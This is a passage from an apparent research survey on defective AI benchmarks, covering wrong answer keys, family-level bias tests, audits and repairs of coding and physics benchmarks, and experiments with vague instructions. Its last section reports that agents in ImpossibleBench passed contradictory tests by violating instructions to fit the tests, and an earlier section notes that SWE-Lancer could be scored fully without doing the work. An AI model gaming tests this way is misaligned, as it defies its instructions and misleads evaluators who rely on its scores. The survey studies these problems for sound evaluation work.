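where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive value means that the responses fit better if models move away from the official answer as they get stronger. That was true of 874 items. Of these, 81% had either a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 highest values, 95% had a wrong key, leaving aside items that were a matter of taste.

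These percentages depend mostly on GPT-5.4, which judged each official answer after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Land and Bikel also reviewed the items with the highest values by hand, and found that GPT-5.4 detected many of the faults but sometimes accepted the official answer too readily. A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, may share other strong models' misconceptions and agree with them when they reject a correct official answer. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models have in common.

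Land and Bikel found a possible example in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Six of its 165 items had positive values. On hard questions like these, weak models may guess while strong models converge on a plausible wrong option. This produces the same response pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel counted all six keys as correct because only a specialist could judge them, so some may be wrong.

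Land and Bikel's method can't detect a fault that makes every model get an item wrong. Before fitting the curves, they removed all items on which the models in this check gave the same answer. On 27 of the removed items, that answer disagreed with the key. They read these 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

The 84% and the 95% don't apply to items flagged for DIF, because the two kinds of flag respond to different patterns. Suppose families A and B each have 20 models with the same range of ability, and a missing package stops A's scaffold on one task. All of A's models fail, while the stronger ten of B's pass. Across both families, 10 of the 20 strongest models pass and none of the 20 weakest do. The task therefore correlates well with the rest of the benchmark, and Δℓ is negative. Neither method would flag it, but a DIF test might. Conversely,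 both methods will flag an item with a wrong answer key that affects the two families equally, but a DIF test will not.

The share of family DIF flags that come from defects is still unknown. Stewart and colleagues didn't establish the cause of any of their 13 flags, and Zheng and Yang couldn't explain the family patterns they found in exam-style benchmarks.

### Signs of training on the items

Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel looked at six reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. On the preference items they had flagged as mislabelled, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Skywork had trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers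 may have tuned it towards the benchmarks' quirks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because Skywork hasn't released the training data.

If a whole family had learned the wrong answers in this way, a DIF flag on those items would have two causes, the wrong key and the family's training on it, and correcting the key would turn the family's advantage into a disadvantage. Training on a sound item is much harder to spot, because a model that memorised the right answer gives the same response as one that worked it out.

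### Trying the tests on known differences

Another way to judge a DIF method is to use it where the groups almost certainly differ, or certainly don't. Translation is a good example of the first case. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gave about 100 open models the same questions in several languages, so the groups were language versions rather than model families. The benchmarks were MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 exam questions in each of seven languages.

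As anchors, Dhar and colleagues took the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version, after allowing for the language being harder overall, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction:

| Benchmark | Average share of tested items flagged | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
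|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

For comparison, ETS would call a shift of 0.64 large in this type of IRT model. The highest rates were in Swahili on Global MMLU and in Swahili and Telugu on MGSM. Both languages are very different from English, so the pattern suggests the method is detecting a real effect.

A flagged translation may be correct, so the flags don't show that half the translations are bad. A mistranslated number would be a defect, but a perfect Swahili translation could also be unusually hard because it contains words the models rarely saw in training. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the unstable items, but only a Swahili speaker could tell which are wrong. The exact flag rates also depend on the anchors, which the researchers chose from the same data because they looked stable.

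Zeinfeld and colleagues tried the opposite check, on groups that shouldn't differ. Their main analysis compared six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with people on two tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots answered each test 20 times. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the exam questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

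To see how many flags might be due to chance, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of the human test-takers, so that any flag would be false, and repeated the analysis 50 times. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false flags on many questions. Logistic regression produced none on the exam, but on the chemistry test it wrongly flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs. Performance on those three questions barely correlated with performance on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, and only for questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20.

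This check probably underestimates the false flags in the main comparison, because each placebo group had 60 different people, whereas the chatbot group had repeated runs of only six models, which vary less independently. One set of labels in the published results also is probably reversed, since the two tests disagree about which group has the advantage on all 20 questions that both flagged. For example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts got chemistry question 6 right, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. The placebo counts don't depend on those labels.

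Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the questions that logistic regression had flagged. They attributed eight of the flags to differences in skill between chatbots and students, not to faults in the questions. Chatbots avoided a common misconception about table salt and kept track of quantities through a series of dilutions. Students were better at interpreting incomplete diagrams and at noticing what a subtle phrase implied. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favoured and didn't examine any unflagged questions for comparison. The newer chatbots may also have seen the questions in training, which would help them avoid mistakes.

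### What to do with a flagged item

A DIF flag is a good reason to inspect an item, but not to delete it. Land and Bikel describe their flagged items as a queue for review, and Maeda and Lu warn against removing flagged questions automatically. Some of the 13 HarmBench items may be sound requests that one developer's models refuse and another's don't. Safety evaluators want to know about such differences, and deleting the items would hide them. Ai2 points out that anyone with question-level estimates could also abuse deletion by removing the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

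An inspector can start by matching the models again using only items of the same type. If the flag disappears, the whole type needs checking, since either a shared grading fault or a second ability would make it disappear. If the flag remains but the item barely correlates with the rest of the benchmark, chance becomes a more likely explanation, and the item is worth testing again with new runs or new models.

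The next step is to read the failed attempts by the family that did worse. An attempt that stopped because a program was missing, or that reached the right answer in a format the grader rejected, is much better evidence of a defect than any p-value. Repairing the item and running both families again shows how much of the gap the defect caused. The inspector should also read some unflagged items, because no DIF test can flag an item that every model fails.

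## Audits and repairs: how scores move when defective tasks are fixed

Auditors look for defects by reading the tasks, so they can catch defects that leave no pattern in the models' responses. To measure how a defective task affected the scores, they can repair it and grade the models again, or delete it and recalculate the averages. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about which models' scores the defects had lowered.

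### How common defects are

For the largest audit so far, Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read a task's files and list its faults. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Roughly, a fault is major if most experienced developers, given only the instructions, couldn't reliably produce work that the tests accept. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with a major fault ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

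Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and fully agreed with 73% of them, or 91% counting partial agreement. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, about 19% of all tasks would have a real major fault, plus any the agent missed. The agent can also read records of models' attempts at a task. When it did this for SWE-bench Verified, reviewers fully agreed with 92% of the 25 major findings they checked.

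The 42.2% for safety is less certain. The 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of which was in the safety group. The rate also varies widely within that group. The agent found major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, but in only 12 of 150 in DeceptionBench and 8 of 110 in OS-Harm.

OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks in more depth. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct work. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. The 138 were problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The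 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents put the share at 27.4%, and a review by engineers put it at 34.1%.

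Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. On others, a model may guess the hidden requirement or remember it from training.

Estimates also depend on how serious a fault must be to count. Without seeing any attempts, Auto Benchmark Audit found major faults in 11.6% of the same 731 tasks, far below OpenAI's figure. Including tasks with only minor faults raises the total to 31%.

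Smaller audits also show that careful construction doesn't prevent defects. Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* introduces BenchGuard, which uses language models to cross-check a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. One instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for drug names.

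### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions to measure how much the faults distort comparisons, which a count of faults doesn't show.

They used AI agents to find the faults. One agent gathered each task's files, records of earlier runs and bug reports from users. A second diagnosed the task and drafted a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers then decided what to change. Their review was necessary because only 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were ultimately repaired, and the agents missed 28.6% of the repaired tasks.

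The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the grader disagreed. Twelve tasks had drifted since release, and eight had environment problems such as too little memory. Some had more than one fault. The table shows a few of the revised tasks, with pass rates for all the agents combined:

| Task | Main fault | Before | After |
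|---|---|---|---|
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instructions and test disagreed about how to pass arguments to the program | 0% | 53.3% |
| `polyglot-c-py` | Grader rejected correct work if any extra file was in the folder | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Test accepted only one way of building the software | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `install-windows-3.11` | Test looked for a control file at a path the instructions didn't give | 0% | 23.3% |
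| `overfull-hbox` | Broken build left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted bad work | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The task `sam-cell-seg` is a real example of a score loss that isn't visible in the responses. The instructions listed the program's arguments by position, but the test supplied them as named options, so a program written as instructed couldn't pass. Every agent failed until the repair. The pass rate afterwards combines the model families, so it doesn't show which families' scores the fault had lowered most.

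If the other 61 tasks stayed the same, the changes to the 28 would raise the average agent's score by about 4.2 points, with five tasks accounting for 3.4 of those points. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28, in some cases because the repair made the task stricter.

The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved more than three places, but scores changed by up to 12 points. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

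new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

The expected gain was 3.7 points for an agent that had scored 40% and 4.9 points for one that had scored 70%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above expectation and rose three places in the ranking, while Codex with GPT-5.4 scored below expectation. The two weakest agents, which had both scored under 40%, lost points.

The score drops among the lowest-scoring agents probably have to do with ability. Nineteen of the 28 revised tasks were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks gained little from the fixes, and they lost some of their passes on tasks that became stricter. Strong agents therefore gained more than weak ones, as expected if the defects changed the scores of equally able models by the same amount.

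The result for Opus 4.6 looks more like a difference between families, but a single agent is weak evidence about a family, and luck could explain a good part of the result. The agents reattempted the tasks, so their scores would have changed a little even without repairs. Suppose each agent tries each task three times, and its chance of passing is 89% on some tasks and 11% on the others. The difference between two runs of the benchmark would then have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. With 19 agents, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one ended up 7 points or more from the line.

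GPT-5.4 also gained relatively little from the repairs in a second scaffold. Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit and counted the tasks that each solved at least once. GPT-5.4, running in Terminus-2 instead of Codex, solved hardly any more tasks after the repairs, while GLM 5.1 solved eight more and overtook it. But GLM 5.1 was running in Claude Code, so the difference between the two models could be due to their scaffolds.

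### Repairs that lower scores

Repairing a grader that is too lenient turns some passes into failures. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a case with τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests by changing a database. τ-bench's grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution to work out what the database should contain at the end, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. τ-bench's own software isn't affected, because it records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's evaluation software read the database again after the session, when it already held the correct answer.

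Chen then took the recorded actions from 4,320 attempts and replayed them on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

Chen regraded the same attempts, so random variation between runs can't explain why some agents' scores fell more than others'. Differences in ability could explain it without any family effect. If a grader passes nearly everything, the agents that fail most often get the most undeserved passes, so they lose the most when the grader is fixed. Before the fix, weak agents would have scored almost as well as strong ones, whichever family they came from.

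The same benchmark can contain some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) covers benchmarks in which models must prove mathematical statements in the computer language Lean. Twenty of the statements were impossible to prove as written. Two models solved none of them, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were easier than the problems they were meant to express, and correcting a set of those lowered the pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel in the total, so a score that barely changes after an audit may still have been wrong on many items. Corrected ScienceAgentBench scores also went up for some models and down for others.

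Repairs also make it unsafe to compare a new score with an old one. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a benchmark of office tasks, the same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. If an evaluator took one family's result from the old version and another's from the new, that eight-point gap could be mistaken for a difference in ability between the families.

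### A worked example with deleted tasks

Deleting tasks takes much less work than repairing them, because nobody has to run the models again. Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor fault from the public results for Terminal-Bench 2 and recalculated the scores. The table below shows the 15 best entries after the deletion, in order of their original scores. The percentages are consistent with five attempts per task and the deletion of 28 of the 89 tasks, so the last column can be calculated from them.

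| Scaffold and model | Original score | After deletion | Gain | Pass rate on deleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 8.6 | 64% |
| ForgeCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 88.2% | 6.4 | 68% |
| ForgeCode, GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 87.5% | 5.7 | 69% |
| TongAgents, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 86.9% | 6.7 | 66% |
| SageAgent, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.4% | 89.2% | 10.8 | 55% |
| ForgeCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 85.9% | 7.5 | 62% |
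| Droid, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 89.5% | 12.2 | 51% |
| Capy, Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.3% | 86.6% | 11.3 | 51% |
| Simple Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 75.1% | 87.9% | 12.8 | 47% |
| Terminus-KIRA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 87.5% | 12.7 | 47% |
| Terminus-KIRA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 88.4% | 13.6 | 45% |
| Mux, GPT-5.3-Codex | 74.6% | 87.2% | 12.6 | 47% |
| MAYA-V2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 83.7% | 11.6 | 47% |
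| CodeBrain-1, GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.3% | 84.3% | 13.9 | 40% |
| IndusAGI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 69.1% | 83.9% | 14.8 | 37% |

The six GPT-5.3-Codex entries gain 12.9 points on average, and the three Gemini 3.1 Pro entries gain 9.0. The faulty tasks may therefore have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores by about four points more than Gemini's.

But the Gemini entries started higher, at 77.8% on average compared with 74.1%, and entries that start high tend to gain less. If *f* is the share of tasks deleted, *S* the original score and *q* the pass rate on the deleted tasks, then

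gain = (*S* − *q*) × *f* / (1 − *f*).

Deleting tasks raises an entry's score only to the extent that the entry did worse on those tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. An entry at 82.2% can gain at most 17.8 points, while one at 69.1% could in principle gain 30.9. High scores also come partly from passing more of the tasks that Wang and colleagues later deleted. A fair comparison therefore requires entries with similar starting scores.

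Five entries started within half a point of 75%. The two using GPT-5.3-Codex gained 12.6 and 12.8 points, the one using Gemini gained 12.7, and the two using Claude Opus 4.6 gained 11.3 and 13.6. The biggest difference is between the two Claude entries, and the GPT and Gemini gains all fall between them.

A gap remains between the two entries that started at 78.4%. SageAgent with GPT-5.3-Codex gained 10.8 points, 3.3 more than ForgeCode with Gemini. The difference amounts to ten attempts out of 445, since SageAgent passed ten more attempts than ForgeCode on the tasks that were kept and ten fewer on the deleted ones. This could happen if SageAgent always solved two of the kept tasks that ForgeCode never solved, and the reverse was true of two deleted tasks.

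Matching on the original score isn't ideal either, because that score includes the faulty tasks. If the audit found the right tasks, the remaining 61 are a better basis for matching. ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, both running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 88.2% and 88.4% on those 61. But ForgeCode passed 68% of its attempts at the deleted tasks, while Terminus-KIRA passed 45%. Terminus-KIRA's pass rate on them was similar with Gemini, at 47%.

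In these few rows, the scaffold seems to matter more than the model family. ForgeCode may be better at hard tasks in general, or it may happen to meet requirements that the graders checked but the instructions left out. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

A top-15 list is also a poor sample for measuring gains. Wang and colleagues picked the 15 entries with the highest scores after the deletion, and the lowest of those scores was 83.7%. An entry that started at 70% therefore had to gain 13.7 points to appear, while one that started at 80% needed only 3.7. As a result, the list leaves out low-scoring entries that gained little. This inflates the average gain of any family with many entries near the bottom of the list, and the two lowest starting scores both belong to GPT-5.3-Codex.

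The full leaderboard would solve that problem, but entries that share a model aren't independent, and the teams that submit them choose which scaffold to use with which model. Separating the effect of model family from that of scaffold requires running each model in the same set of scaffolds.

### Repairing or deleting

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This increase isn't evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing the same number of sound tasks with the same pass rates would have raised the averages equally.

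Repairing defective tasks can show how much of the failure on them comes from defects and how much from difficulty. On the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%, so agents still failed more than half the time on working versions. Deleting these tasks instead would have removed that difficulty along with the defects and made every agent look closer to perfect than it was.

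Deleting defective tasks can also hide differences between models. In the earlier example with ten defective tasks, model A leads model B by 68 to 63 after the tasks are repaired, but both score 60 out of 90 if the tasks are deleted. The tie is accurate for the remaining tasks, but if only the deleted tasks tested, say, work with images, the benchmark no longer tests that.

The ranking also depends on how many tasks are deleted. Warp, a coding agent, originally ranked 11th on SWE-bench Verified. It rose to fourth when Wang and colleagues deleted tasks with major or minor faults, but fell to 15th when they deleted only those with major faults. The agents originally ranked fourth to 15th had scored within three points of one another, so a few tasks were enough to reorder them.

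Repairing tasks requires judgement too. When the instructions and the grader disagree, Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changes the grader to accept any correct solution, whereas Z.ai's earlier version changes the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the grader because spelling out what it expects can reveal part of the solution. Sometimes the instructions have to change instead. The grader for `query-optimize` sensibly checked that the agent hadn't altered the database, but the instructions didn't mention this requirement, so the maintainers added it.

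Changing resource limits raises a similar problem. A task with too little time or memory needs more, but a generous limit can make it easier than its author intended. The maintainers gave each such task either roughly its original allowance or at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. They deliberately didn't adjust the limits to preserve the old pass rates. This makes sense if those rates were wrong, though a limit based on one reference solution may still suit some agents better than others.

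### Audits that start from failures

Reading every task takes a long time, so auditors often begin with the ones that models fail. They may then find the faults that hurt the models whose failures they read and miss those that hurt other models. OpenAI chose its 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified because its own model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A problem that o3 always solved but Claude failed because of a faulty test would not have been among them.

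An audit of only one family's failures can bias a comparison that was fair. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Defects make ten of them unsolvable for family A only and ten others unsolvable for family B only, and a model from either family solves 80% of the tasks that work for it. The defects lower both scores equally, to 72%, so the comparison is fair. If auditors then examine A's failures and delete the ten tasks that are defective for A, its score rises to 72 out of 90, or 80%. B had solved eight of the deleted tasks, so its score falls to 64 out of 90, or 71%. A now has an undeserved lead of nine points. Repairing the ten tasks instead would also favour A, by 80% to 72%.

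This may have happened to some extent in a recent audit of physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six benchmarks and separate real mistakes by the models from faulty questions and faulty grading. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they deleted the faulty ones. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of solids and other dense matter, they didn't select by failure, and they repaired faulty questions where they could. Three of the six show the difference:

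| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol began almost level on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol led by three points, or three to four questions out of 116. The auditors had deleted 86 questions, all from a group that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and Fable 5 would probably have passed a few of them. The new lead could therefore be due entirely to how the auditors chose questions.

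The change on PHYBench is harder to attribute to the selection of questions. GPT-5.6-Sol went from last place, 20 points behind Gemini, to first. The selection helped it here too, but only 13 questions were removed. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol would have failed all 13 and Gemini would have passed them all, putting them back would give Gemini a lead of only about 13 points, so at least seven points of the change must have another cause.

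The grader is the most likely cause of the uneven gains. PHYBench's original grader compares the form of a model's formula with that of the reference answer, and it can reject a formula that is algebraically identical. In one problem the correct answer was √6*P*/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol received no credit for the equivalent *P*/(3√6). If GPT-5.6-Sol tends to write answers in a different form from the reference solutions, and Gemini tends to use the same form, this grader will penalise GPT-5.6-Sol more. The three models' scores rose by between 43 and 64 points on the corrected benchmark and ended within three points of one another, as one would expect if a fault had lowered the scores of equally able models by different amounts. However, the corrected runs also used a new prompt, and its effect on how models present their answers could account for some of the change.

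In CMT-Benchmark, by contrast, the reviewers didn't choose questions based on which models had failed them, and the same type of grader marked both versions. The corrections raised all three models' scores by 26 to 32 points and left their order unchanged. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0, equivalent to one question out of 49. So the faults here mainly made all three models look much worse at physics than they are.

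Wang and colleagues considered a related objection to their audit. Auto Benchmark Audit flags more tasks when it reads models' attempts than when it sees only the task files, so it might simply be flagging whatever the agent failed. If so, nearly all of the tasks with major flags would be ones the agent had failed. But on most of the benchmarks where they compared the two approaches, the share of tasks flagged even though the agent had passed them was at least as large with the attempts as without them.

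This is good evidence that the flags don't just reproduce the scores. It doesn't show that the flags are unbiased across model families, because Wang and colleagues didn't break the results down by family. An auditor could flag many tasks that agents passed and still be better at noticing the faults that affect one developer's models.

The auditor's own model family might also matter. BenchGuard ran five language models on 50 biology tasks, and the faults they reported differed. Only GPT-5.4 reported that the AI judge marking the answers was biased towards a particular method. The two Claude models reported 30 cases where the grader ignored randomness in the results, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and none for the two Gemini models. If an audit uses only one of these models, the kinds of fault that model tends to report will influence which faults get fixed. Together, the five models exactly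 matched 20 of the 24 issues that human experts had found, while the best single model matched 13. The choice of auditor made less difference for Terminal-Bench. Claude Code and Codex usually agreed on the main fault in each task, with a kappa of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The safest approach is to review every task, whether or not any model failed it. Buchanan and colleagues tested their audit this way on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. The agents flagged 14 tasks. The Harbor team read all 34 by hand, confirmed 12 of the 14, and found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong answer in the key and a question with two plausible answers. For larger benchmarks, auditors could read the same number of failures from each model family, along with a random sample of passes, without knowing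 which model produced them.

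## Experiments with missing information, faulty tests and leaked answers

Auditors have to work with the defects they find, so they can't easily separate a defect's effect from the difficulty of the task. An experimenter can give the same models two versions of a task that differ in one feature. A model's loss is its pass rate on the sound version minus its pass rate on the altered one, and the defect biases a comparison if two equally able models have different losses. If model A falls from 80% to 60% on 500 tasks while model B falls from 80% to 75%, A's loss is 15 points larger than B's. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points if the results are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

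### Removing and restoring details

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries that left out most of the code and error messages. They ran six models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Each model worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with an instruction to ask questions first. GPT-4o answered the questions, playing a user who had the full report.

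All six models did better when they had to ask questions than with the summary alone, and better still with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 89% of its full-report performance when it had to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the change within each model but not the differences between models. DeepSeek and Llama solved only about 7% and 5% of the issues when they had to ask, so their percentages depend on a few dozen successes. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Llama is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline. Sonnet 4 was also allowed 100 turns and Llama only 30.

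The models differed far more in whether they asked at all. In a second experiment, each model received either the full report or the summary at random, along with a prompt that encouraged questions to varying degrees:

| Model | Asked about vague reports: neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement | Asked about full reports: strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
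| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 91% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 10% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate encouragement made Sonnet 3.5 ask far more often and DeepSeek far less often. Chance couldn't explain such large changes in opposite directions, even if each percentage came from only 50 reports. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 asks too often and Gemini models too rarely, according to *LHAW* (2026), which made 285 underspecified variants of tasks from three agent benchmarks.

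On most benchmarks, a model that stops to ask about a vague task will fail because nobody answers, while one that guesses may pass, so missing details favor models that tend to guess. Whether a guess is right also depends on what the model already knows. Given a vague report about how a program interpreted two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder decided from its memory of published standards that the program's cut-off year was wrong, and its solution was correct. It could have been drawing on general knowledge or remembering the benchmark itself. OpenAI points out that models that saw a task in training pass underspecified tests more often, because they already have the missing information.

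The reverse experiment is to restore a missing detail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark on which OpenAI had judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to drop the ending from "Sample.app", and no system had ever passed. Once the instructions included this detail, all five systems compared in the paper passed, so the omission had lowered each one's score by one task.

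That pattern seems to be common among strong models. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had been failed by every configuration before the repair, and 15 are now solved by every frontier system. Such omissions hide how far the frontier systems are ahead of weaker ones, but don't favour one frontier system over another. The new version also has stricter graders and network rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repaired instructions.

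### Hints in security tasks

Security benchmarks often vary how much help an agent gets. *Cybench* (2024) compared unguided attempts with attempts in which the agent worked through a series of subtasks. *CyberGym* (2025) used four levels of information, and GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the vulnerabilities when given no description of them. But it tested the four levels only on GPT-4.1, so its results can't show whether hints help some model families more than others.

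*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested how hints affected different models. On tasks that involve attacking a website, giving agents the addresses of the vulnerable pages raised average success within three attempts by 12 points. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, gained 19 points, from 28% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 110 tasks, in which case GPT-5.5's gain above the average would be about eight tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The value of a hint also depended on the task. For attacks that continue after an initial break-in, a description of the network did not raise average success, but adding a hint about specific vulnerabilities raised it by 13 points.

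In *ExploitBench* (2026), nine models tried to exploit 41 software bugs with and without coaching. The top level of success was running code of the model's choice on the target. Claude Mythos Preview reached it for 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it, while none of the other eight models reached it in either condition. Coaching made little difference compared with the choice of model.

Withholding a hint isn't necessarily a defect, since finding the vulnerable page may be part of the skill a benchmark is meant to measure. These experiments are relevant to defects only where the grader depends on information that even a highly skilled model couldn't find.

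### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a test contradicts the instructions, a model can pass only by fitting its work to the test instead of following the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates this conflict in 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. One version of each task changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers told the agents to put the instructions ahead of the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had violated the instructions. The agents could read the tests and submit up to ten times.

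Four of the eight models were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, but 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with an added contradiction, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. With 349 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, rarely passed, so pass rates don't divide neatly by family.

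Models with similar cheating rates responded differently when Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and refer a faulty task to a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Prompt wording also affected scores on faulty tasks. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% under the loosest prompt. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%, a difference of about seven standard errors. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original, sound tasks, so an evaluator who tried the prompts only on those tasks would miss this effect.

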